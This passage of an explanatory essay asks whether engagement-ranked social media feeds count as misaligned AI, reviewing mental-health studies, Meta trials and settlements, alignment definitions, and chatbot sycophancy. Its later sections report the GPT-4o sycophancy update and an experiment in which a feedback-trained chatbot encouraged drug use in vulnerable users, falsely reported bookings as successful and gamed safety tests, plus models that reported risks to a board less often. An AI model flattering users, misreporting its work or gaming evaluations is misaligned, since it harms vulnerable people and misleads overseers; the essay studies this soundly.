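*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. Exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect, which fits concerns about Instagram's effect on girls, but every participant was an adult.

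A Danish trial did include children. For *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (2024), Schmidt-Persson and colleagues randomly assigned 89 families, with 181 children and teenagers, either to carry on as usual or to hand in their smartphones and cut leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. Children in the second group had fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties afterwards. The effect was about half a standard deviation, much larger than the effects in the American study. But the parents filled in the questionnaires and knew which group they were in, and the families cut back on television and games as well as social media.

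Such experiments may underestimate the harm. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, and may feel worse as a result, even if everyone would be happier without the app. Haidt and Rausch use this argument to support age limits, according to NYU Stern, where Haidt teaches. The experiments may also overestimate the harm, since people who give up Instagram for a study know what the researchers expect and may therefore report feeling better.

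More importantly, all these experiments test social media or screens as a whole. The large experiments that isolated ranking, on Facebook, Instagram and X, recruited adults and mainly studied politics. To find out whether the algorithm itself makes children depressed, researchers would need to give some children a ranked feed and others a chronological one, keep everything else the same and measure their health. Ethics committees might hesitate to approve this, but platforms have long run similar tests to raise engagement.

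Leaving social media probably improves some people's mood slightly, and the evidence doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority. It doesn't show that ranking by engagement caused the rise in teenage depression, and there is very little evidence about how much ranking contributes to whatever harm there is.

### What Meta's own researchers found

Companies have information that academics lack, and lawsuits and whistleblowers have made some of it public. Internal documents can show what a company measured, what its employees believed, and when they knew it. They are weaker evidence about what causes illness, because most of the research in them consists of surveys.

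The best-known example comes from documents that whistleblower Frances Haugen released in 2021. Haidt and Rausch report that one in three teenage girls in a Meta study said Instagram made their body image problems worse, while 22% said it made them better. Béjar later led a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week, and 28% had witnessed bullying. Béjar's figures are more convincing because a girl can report an unwanted message more reliably than she can diagnose the cause of her anxiety.

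The New Mexico trial also revealed a presentation from August 2022, which found that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with "problematic use", and that 7.4% used it late at night, probably in place of sleep. Another presentation, from May 2020, used a diagram to show that fewer notifications would lead to fewer sessions and less time on the app. According to witnesses, an internal report from 2018 had already described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". These documents are good evidence that Meta knew its features kept teenagers on the app, and that some employees thought this was unhealthy.

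In June 2023, Meta's researchers noted that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, who testified for the state as an expert on algorithms, said that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. He said it could instead measure value over the long run, give more weight to safety and well-being, or ask users more often what they value. His testimony supports the claim that Meta had other objectives available, but not an estimate of how much healthier children would be under them.

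### One woman's case in Los Angeles

On 25 March 2026, a jury gave the first verdict on whether addictive design had injured a user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley or KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and testified that she developed depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that half of this was compensation and the rest was punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial.

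The companies argued that her medical records pointed to emotional and physical abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jury only had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her suffering, and whether defective design was responsible, not whether social media was the only or even the main cause. After hearing five weeks of evidence about one woman, the jury of twelve decided that the answer to both questions was probably yes. The verdict isn't evidence about how social media affects the average teenager.

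Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked in his testimony why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. One possible answer comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, in which a user can keep returning long after most of the benefit has gone. The jury also saw a company document that recommended bringing children in "as tweens" to win with teenagers.

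The case provides less evidence about algorithms than the headlines suggest, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore challenged infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, and the judge repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports that when the judge refused the companies a new trial in June, she wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of what she saw there.

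A ranking algorithm, however, chooses content. If it harms a girl by showing her a hundred videos about dieting, the harm is hard to separate from the videos. According to the *JCCP Sargon Ruling* (2025), a Los Angeles decision on expert evidence, the companies objected before the trial that the plaintiffs' experts, and the scientific literature they relied on, failed to distinguish the effects of design from those of content. American law thus encourages plaintiffs to focus on features such as infinite scroll, which least resemble a misaligned AI.

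Meta and YouTube appealed the verdict in July, according to KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending at the time of the verdict. The first federal case brought by a school district did not reach a jury because Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had all settled by May, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

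### A jury and a judge in New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the count was based on 37,500 young users, about a quarter of the state's teenagers.

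The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used Instagram because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had known. The penalty is therefore evidence that Meta misled the public, and it would have been the same if none of the 37,500 children they counted had become depressed.

Biedscheid decided causation after a second phase of the trial, held without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. He found that its platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis and a substantial contributor to it. Under New Mexico law, a cause must be a significant link in producing the harm but "need not be the only explanation". He held that Meta was still responsible even though YouTube and TikTok were more popular with teenagers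 and poverty, violence and abuse also damaged teenagers' health.

The state's expert Zachary Ward, a specialist in health decision science, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. They made up 21% of the children with any mental health concern. The two figures imply that almost half of children that age have at least one, so the category is very broad. Ward also estimated that social media accounted for 26% of symptoms of depression, and for 40% of disordered eating among middle school pupils.

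Estimates of this kind depend on the assumption that the association is causal. The standard formula for the share of cases due to an exposure is:

share = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and R is how many times as likely they are to have the condition because of the exposure. In an invented example, half of all teenagers are heavy users, and heavy users are 1.7 times as likely to be depressed. If heavy use causes the whole difference, it accounts for 26% of cases of depression. If half of the difference arises because depressed teenagers use social media more, R falls to 1.35 and heavy use accounts for 15% of cases.

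Ward adjusted for the other influences that the state's 2023 survey had recorded and drew on published research. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether social media use or the harm came first, and no adjustment can account for influences the survey didn't record. Meta's experts testified that scientific studies hadn't definitively established causation. Biedscheid called their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including the testimony of a psychiatrist who treated the state's children. He also said he would have found harm highly probable even without Ward's percentages.

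The judge's ruling is the most careful official finding that Meta's design harms children, but he had to decide between two parties, using the civil standard of proof and the evidence they brought. He couldn't decline to draw a conclusion, as the National Academies' committee could. NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reports that Meta said it would appeal.

The judge was much more willing to regulate features than ranking. For New Mexico users under 18, he ordered Meta to stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and cap use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month. He refused to order any change to the design of the algorithms, although he had found that they could create harmful feedback loops. He wrote that the state's proposals were vague and would probably violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection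 of speech. He also worried about penalising only one company in a competitive industry. But he did limit the recommender where the evidence against it is strongest, by forbidding Meta to recommend a minor's account to an adult who wasn't already connected to it.

### What Meta agreed to change

Twenty days later, Meta settled with almost every other state. The trial had begun in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled the day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. The states had alleged that Meta designed its platforms to addict children, knew of the harm and lied about it. ABC7 Los Angeles reports in *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) that Meta called the claims unsubstantiated and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*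 (Mealey's, 2026).

Meta (2026) says the settlement is worth about $18 billion over ten years and involves 52 attorneys general. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) gives a range of $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The figures differ mainly because Meta includes Texas, which made a separate agreement, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. About 30% of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and make matching payments.

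| For users under 18 | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Time limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | On by default; a parent can lift it |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | On by default |
| Notifications during school hours | Muted by default, with exceptions such as direct messages |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
| Extreme makeup and cosmetic surgery filters | Blocked |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use | Automatic |
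| Autoplay | On unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |
| Personalised ranking | On unless the teenager or a parent chooses a feed without it |

The size of the settlement doesn't measure the harm, since a company may pay billions because it believes it is guilty or because it fears an unpredictable jury and years of further trials. We also can't tell from the list of changes which features are dangerous, because the two sides bargained over it.

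The time limit will mainly affect heavy users. Haidt and Rausch estimate that the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media, but only about one of those hours on Instagram. The limit also doesn't count direct messages. Critics quoted in TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026) consider the changes modest. The privacy group EPIC calls them an improvement but notes that the chronological feed is optional.

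The settlement could still produce better evidence. Meta will share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, and an auditor will check Meta's compliance each year for five years. Florida didn't join the settlement, so if Meta doesn't make the same changes there, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring states. But time limits, night-time blocks and hidden likes will all be introduced together, so their effects will be hard to separate, and the teenagers who choose an unranked feed will probably differ in other ways from those who don't. The foundation would learn much more about ranking if Meta let it assign teenagers to ranked or unranked feeds at random.

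### Age limits

Australia has gone further than any of these courts by requiring major platforms, since December 2025, to keep people under 16 from having accounts. This addresses the problem Bursztyn's students described, because a teenager who leaves Instagram under such a law leaves with most of her friends.

Australia's law tests a claim that experiments on individuals can't. Haidt and Rausch argue that the main damage comes from moving a whole generation's social life online. If they are right, young Australians' mental health should improve by more than the American deactivation study would predict. To check this, researchers will need to track depression, self-harm and sleep for several years, compare them with trends in similar countries, and find out how many children have lied about their age. The number of accounts that platforms close can't show whether mental health is improving.

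Even if children clearly did better under an age limit, the role of the algorithm would remain uncertain. An age limit removes ranked feeds, but it also removes like counts, late-night notifications and much of children's contact with strangers, and any of these could have caused the harm.

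## Is the algorithm misaligned, or is it doing what the company wants?

Someone could accept every accusation against social media feeds and still deny that they are misaligned. Meta makes its money by selling its users' attention to advertisers, and its feeds gather that attention very effectively. On this view, the feeds do what Meta wants, and if the results are bad, the fault is in the goal Meta gave them. The economists Mazzucato and Strauss (2024) write that using algorithms to maximise engagement "is how Big Tech firms maximize shareholder value", and they call for new rules to protect the public.

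As an argument, the objection has four premises:

1. An AI system is aligned if it does what its operator wants.
2. A company that runs a feed wants engagement.
3. The feed produces engagement.
4. When an aligned system does harm, the operator is to blame, and the remedy is regulation, not alignment research.

The first three premises imply that the feed is aligned, and the last leaves the problem to legislators and courts. Hardly anyone disputes that feeds produce engagement. People who were given a chronological feed by Guess and colleagues in 2020 spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. The other premises are more doubtful.

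### What does the company want?

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) imagine a developer called Mark who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes political polarisation worse. In one version of the story Mark is dismayed, while in the other he finds out and doesn't change course.

If Mark is dismayed by what his feed did, they treat it as a failure of direct alignment, because a directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with its operator's and this one damaged something he cared about. If he is indifferent, they treat it as a failure of social alignment, which takes account of everyone the system affects, because the feed did what he wanted at other people's expense.

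Nobody could tell these two feeds apart by reading the code. They differ in whether Mark cares what his feed does, and that difference may fade. If he is dismayed in March but has still changed nothing by December, he starts to look like the Mark who never cared.

Anyone who assumes the company wants engagement is confusing what its engineers wrote down with what its managers wanted. Korinek and Balwit point out that people who delegate a task to a machine must first work out what they want, then convey it, then rely on the machine to carry it out. The dismayed Mark went wrong at the first step by choosing too narrow a goal. Mazzucato and Strauss themselves say that short-term profits often override a company's longer-term business objectives, in which case maximising engagement can fail even the shareholders. A clearer example is that Instagram recommended teenagers to groomers, which presumably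 nobody at Meta wanted.

Following its instructions doesn't show that the feed is aligned, because the machines that AI safety researchers fear would also follow theirs. Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that the objectives that lead to catastrophe will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted". But the owner of the paperclip factory would be horrified by what his machine did, whereas the indifferent Mark isn't horrified by what the feed did. Russell's argument therefore applies to the feed only if the company would have wanted it to do something else.

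Most companies probably fall somewhere between the two Marks. They regret the harm but wouldn't give up much money to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could run either of two feeds:

| | Revenue | Harm to other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed A | 100 | 30 |
| Feed B | 95 | 5 |

If the company treats each unit of harm as equivalent to losing w units of revenue, it prefers feed B when:

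95 − 5w > 100 − 30w, which means w > 0.2

A company with w = 0.5 would prefer B. If it runs A because nobody measured the harm, or because its engineers never thought of B, that is a failure of direct alignment. A company with w = 0.1 prefers A even with full information. B is still better for society, by 90 to 70, if the harm is counted in full, so this is a failure of social alignment. Better measurement would change the first company's choice but not the second's. A tax of slightly more than 0.1 per unit of harm would make the second company choose B.

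### Knowing about the harm

People often sort AI disasters into misuse, where somebody wanted the bad outcome, misalignment, where the AI pursued it against its makers' wishes, and accident. Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that these categories are hard to separate in ordinary commerce. She imagines Bob, who buys an AI system that will save his business, although he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. That outcome requires both misaligned systems, whose strange values it serves, and people like Bob who knowingly choose it.

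Her example is much more extreme than a feed, but the indifferent Mark is in a similar position. He didn't set out to divide the country, and the ranking model found the divisive posts without his help, but he then kept it running.

Whether a company knew about the harm matters a great deal for blame but less for the mechanism, because learning about the harm does not by itself change how the feed works. Korinek and Balwit note that an operator may have little incentive to find out about harm to others, and that a lack of transparency makes harm easier to cover up.

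Meta's internal documents show that it knew about some risks to teenagers, so the dismayed Mark is a poor model of the company in that case, at least after the first warnings. It is harder to judge what companies knew about polarisation, because even large experiments have found small effects or none. Korinek and Balwit's indifferent Mark learns of "stark increases in political polarization", but a real company is unlikely to have had such clear proof.

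### Whose goals count?

Alignment means serving the operator only under some definitions, and many researchers don't make clear whose goals they mean. Korinek and Balwit point out that Russell and others define alignment by "our" objectives or values without saying who "we" are.

In 2022, while Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter, Korinek and Justin Bullock applied the distinction to the company in a Brookings article, *@elonmusk and @twitter*. They concluded that Twitter's recommender "seems to be in direct alignment", because it was very effective at keeping users engaged, but that it polluted public debate. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it. Newspapers have externalities too, but Bullock and Korinek argue that editors' professional norms limit them, whereas a recommender that replaces an editor isn't bound by such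 norms.

They also doubt that companies can solve the problem by removing posts that break the rules, since the posts that come closest to breaking them often get the strongest reactions. (Piccardi and colleagues' results on X suggest that this may not hold everywhere.)

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that no complex system is simply aligned or misaligned. A system's objective may be a poor proxy, the people in charge may be unable to see what it is doing, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the rest. We should therefore ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and a claim that the feed is aligned is incomplete without those details.

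Social alignment is also difficult because society doesn't have a single set of goals. Korinek and Balwit cite Condorcet's 18th-century observation that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best option. They therefore ask only that a system respect the choices on which society broadly agrees. Almost everyone agrees that Instagram shouldn't introduce children to groomers. Most people probably dislike partisan hatred too, but they disagree about how much angry political speech a platform should hide to reduce it by a degree or two. Social alignment therefore fits some of the harms to children better than it fits polarisation, the example Korinek and Balwit chose.

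Compulsive scrolling fits less neatly because the person it hurts is the user, who in some sense agreed to use the product. It is reasonable to say this of an adult, but much less so of an eleven-year-old.

### A different kind of social alignment

Jonker (2023), in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, uses the same term differently. He wants AI safety researchers to study how technology affects people's ability to cooperate with each other, which is a separate question from whose goals a system should serve.

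He uses driving as a comparison. A car's indicator stalk is part of the interface between driver and car, but the light it operates lets drivers cooperate with one another, as do roundabouts and traffic laws. An engineer could perfect every control in the car without learning whether the junction works. Similarly, a feed could show each user exactly what they wanted and still leave users less able to live together. Milli and colleagues found a hint of this when they re-ranked tweets by users' stated wishes, and attacks on the users' political opponents stayed about as common.

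Jonker considers the objection that this is ordinary alignment with cooperation as the goal. He replies that even if it is, researchers have neglected the subject, and a separate name might help change that. He also argues that alignment researchers ask how to engineer a system to fit goals we already have, while people often form and revise their goals by cooperating.

The answer about neglect is the stronger one. Alignment researchers can ask how a system will affect its users' goals, as Carroll and colleagues did in their simulations, but most of the technical work Jonker lists concerns the machine and not the people around it. He also says that platforms have "played an important part" in recent polarisation, which is more than the experiments show. The Bluesky experiment by Brady's team gives his agenda better support. In that experiment, the engagement feed made people think others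 in their network were more hostile to the other party.

### One feed, three verdicts

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that "AI alignment" refers to at least three different ideals, which differ even in what researchers are trying to align. The table applies these ideals to a feed that increases engagement and also does some harm.

| Ideal | What it requires | Verdict on the feed |
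| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | The system's measurable behaviour matches its developers' intentions | Aligned, if engagement is what they intended |
| Social judiciousness | The system, as people actually use it, doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society | Misaligned, if it increases hostility or makes children ill |
| Takeover avoidance | A very capable AI doesn't pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people | No sign of the danger |

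Jha and colleagues say that recommenders that maximise clicks but cause addiction or polarisation may succeed at task reliability and fail at social judiciousness. Predicting clicks more accurately would then improve the system by the first standard and might make it worse by the second.

Under their short definition of takeover avoidance, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Read literally, that could include a feed that learned to make a girl want more dieting videos. But the researchers who hold this ideal worry about systems that hide their objectives and resist correction, and Facebook's ranking model did nothing to prevent the company from reducing the weight given to reshares.

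Jha and colleagues also claim that no single ideal can unite the three, because a change that serves one may damage another. That doesn't follow. A drug can help the heart and damage the liver, and both organs matter to health. The paper's advice that researchers should say which ideal they mean is still sound, because two people may agree about everything Mark's feed does even though one calls it aligned and the other calls it misaligned.

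### Is the feed trying to do what the company wants?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gives the definition that seems most favourable to the objection. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this "intent alignment".

The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. The assistant may buy apples for somebody who prefers oranges, or overlook a bad side effect of an action, and still be aligned. The definition doesn't mention society, and Korinek and Balwit observe that the operator may want something that does great harm to others.

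Neither Mark's feed tries to do what he wants, so we can't call one aligned for helping an indifferent man or the other aligned for making an honest mistake. The ranking model contains no representation of Mark or his wishes. It predicts clicks, and other software sorts the posts. Unlike the model, a helpful employee who was told to raise engagement and noticed that users were starting to hate each other would ask whether Mark still wanted to go ahead.

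Christiano says it may not be meaningful to ask whether a very limited system is aligned with somebody it can't recognise or communicate with. He also thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but that doesn't mean people are trying to have as many children as possible. By the same reasoning, engineers can optimise a feed for engagement without giving it any intention to please the company.

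Christiano's definition was meant for more capable machines, and it doesn't clearly settle whether the feed is misaligned. He says a broader definition would also be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because he thinks it isolates the most urgent problem and leaves out others that need different techniques. Someone could share those priorities and still believe that feeds do serious harm.

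### Companies as misaligned optimisers

Even if a feed does exactly what its company wants, the company may be pursuing the wrong goal. Russell has made this point about shareholder capitalism in general, telling the NZ Herald that we could think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit: "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine." O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* similarly compares corporations to paperclip maximisers, drawing on the science fiction writer Charlie Stross.

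Rosenstein (2026), in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, applies the idea to a feature he helped create. He had hoped likes would connect friends, but he writes that addiction was more profitable than connection, so the button became a tool for capturing attention. He accuses corporations of having engaged in "reward hacking" since the Gilded Age of the late 19th century. In AI research, reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Rosenstein distinguishes technical alignment, or whether an AI does what we ask, from economic alignment, or whether the economy rewards us for asking for the right things.

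The comparison works best where profit is supposed to be a proxy for serving people. ProMarket (2025) explains how the proxy fails on social media. If users had many good alternatives, platforms would have to design for what users wanted. But the large platforms face little threat from new competitors, and their existing rivals also depend on advertising, so design tends to favour advertisers.

This explanation fits compulsive use better than polarisation. With more choice, a tired parent might move the family to a calmer app, but a partisan who enjoys an angry feed has no reason to leave it.

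Lawyers make a similar comparison for a different purpose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who considers AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". That problem is usually how to make managers serve shareholders, which resembles direct alignment, whereas Rosenstein complains that managers serve shareholders too well.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the analogy. First, it applies to almost any profitable harm. Rosenstein also blames economic misalignment for opioids, sensational news and neighbourhoods with no fresh fruit. If all of these are alignment failures, calling feeds misaligned doesn't identify anything particular about them. Second, companies consist of people, who can object, resign or go to the press. Frances Haugen leaked Meta's research, Arturo Béjar testified against the company after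 leaving it, and courts and state governments have forced it to change some of its products.

On this second point, a participant in the forum discussion *social media feeds misaligned when viewed through ai safety* suggests that capitalism may already be a misaligned optimiser, but says that it has so far been built out of humans and the danger is that it will come to be built mostly out of AI. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that language models given a profit objective rated the same risk as less severe and were 13.9 percentage points less likely to report it to the company's board. An equally forceful safety objective produced no comparable shift. The study tested chatbot-style models, not feeds, but it suggests that a company that replaced employees like Béjar with software might hear fewer warnings.

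### Who should fix it?

If a company doesn't know about a harm it would want to prevent, its own staff can largely fix the problem by measuring more than engagement and changing the algorithm's objective. Outsiders can make the company check for such harms. Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments for AI systems, like those governments already require before anyone builds a motorway or pipeline.

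If the company knows about the harm and prefers the money, better measurement won't be enough. For such cases, Korinek and Balwit recommend taxing activities that are acceptable in some amount and banning those that society finds too harmful to allow. They also want rules that apply directly to AI systems, not only to the companies that run them, partly because software can be easier to check than people. For example, it was hard to prove that a bank's loan officers were biased when each made decisions individually. For feeds, Bullock and Korinek would require companies to disclose what their recommenders optimise, and suggest limiting the use of these systems to influence minors. They don't want governments alone to decide how platforms moderate content.

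If the harm comes from what the economy rewards, rules for one company may just send its users to another. ProMarket's analysis points towards more competition as a remedy. Rosenstein wants the public to decide what the economy should reward, and cites cigarette taxes and cities where residents vote on part of the budget. The taxes are relevant to feeds, but it is less clear how budget votes would change what feeds show.

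Several of these remedies are political, so engineers can't solve the whole problem, as the objection says, but there is still work for them to do. Jha and colleagues warn against confusing questions of policy with questions of scientific scope. The objection's last premise makes this mistake, because who should be held responsible for a harm is a separate question from what produces it. Brady's team built an engagement feed on Bluesky for research, with no advertisers to please, and it still showed people more outrage than a chronological feed did. The profit motive explains why companies rank by engagement, but not why this ranking favours outrage.

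Regulators also need to know what changes to ask for. A tax on harm will move a company from feed A to feed B only if somebody has designed feed B. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid refused to order changes to the design of Meta's algorithms partly because the state's proposals were too vague. Research on ranking could make such proposals more precise. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternative rankings meant to reduce polarisation, but nobody has run a comparable test of rankings designed to protect children's health.

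## Has the same failure appeared in chatbots?

If feeds go wrong because they optimise people's reactions instead of what people want, other systems trained on people's reactions should go wrong too. Chatbots are a useful test because they differ from feeds. They write answers instead of ranking posts, and companies can sell them by subscription. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users should sometimes please them by saying things that are untrue or against their interests, which is called sycophancy. This prediction would fail if such training only made chatbots more helpful, or if they flattered people just as much without it.

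### How approval rewards flattery

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text, and its makers then train it to give good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training at OpenAI. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People at OpenAI decide how much each signal counts, just as people at a social media company set the weights of likes and reshares in a feed.

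One possible signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can give an answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons why it can mislead. People tend to approve of answers that support what they already think. They rate an answer at once, while the harm from bad advice may take much longer to appear. They also can't always see what the chatbot did, so they may give it a thumbs-up for a flight it failed to book.

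Here are invented ratings for two answers to someone who wants to put their savings into a doubtful business:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating from all other signals | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total if thumbs-ups count for 20% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Total if thumbs-ups count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once thumbs-ups count for more than a third of the total. Training will then make the model more flattering, even though the other signals combined still favour honesty.

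### The GPT-4o update

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in spring 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users tested it with absurd business ideas and signs of delusion, and it kept responding with cheerful approval, according to an essay on jasmi.news.

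The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval.

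The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. If training has led a model to flatter users for approval, measuring approval again will make the flattery look like an improvement.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

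This is the best evidence that the failure has recurred in a product, but it doesn't come from an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up signal. The former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that including any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still thinks the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

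The episode is also easier to classify than most feeds. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. The update therefore went against its operator's written intentions, which makes it a failure of direct alignment in Korinek and Balwit's terms. The essay on jasmi.news disagrees, arguing that OpenAI could always have made the model less obsequious, so the misalignment lay between the company's safety interests and its product goals, and between what users say they want and what they click on. That is a fair reason not to treat the episode as a loss of control. But OpenAI didn't know what it was releasing, and the update was still faulty even though the company could fix it in four days.

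### Flattering the people who fall for it

Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme version of the failure. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users played by other language models. The chatbot acted as a therapist, booked tickets, advised users tempted to do something harmful, and answered political questions.

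In Williams and colleagues' first tests, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist chatbot was encouraging violence and drug abuse in people who wanted to hear it, and the booking assistant was reporting success after an error. The adviser left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. In the political setting, the model was already quite sycophantic before this training and became more so. Flattery therefore doesn't come only from rewarding approval. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the flattery in ordinary chatbots comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text the models first learned from.

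Most people would disapprove of a therapist encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers then made only some users vulnerable to such encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the researchers report the same result without the hint.

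An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are vulnerable. Among ordinary users, 60% approve of honest advice and 20% approve of harmful encouragement. Among vulnerable users, 30% approve of honest advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-ups |
| --- | --- |
| Advises everyone honestly | 594 |
| Encourages everyone | 214 |
| Encourages only the 20 vulnerable users | 606 |

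The policy that is worst for those 20 people gets the highest score. A company that tracked only total approval would see it rise by 2% and might well release the change.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the tests. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to talk customers out of travelling instead.

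None of this involved real users, whose approval may be harder to win by such means. Still, the result shows that a model can fail this way with very little foresight. The model trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges, so it wasn't trying to change users' tastes for a much later reward, as Russell feared feeds would. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, though they attribute that to unstable training.

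### Writing for an audience

Language models can also write the posts that a feed ranks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write social media posts about news articles. For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning post. In the version shown here, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

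| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
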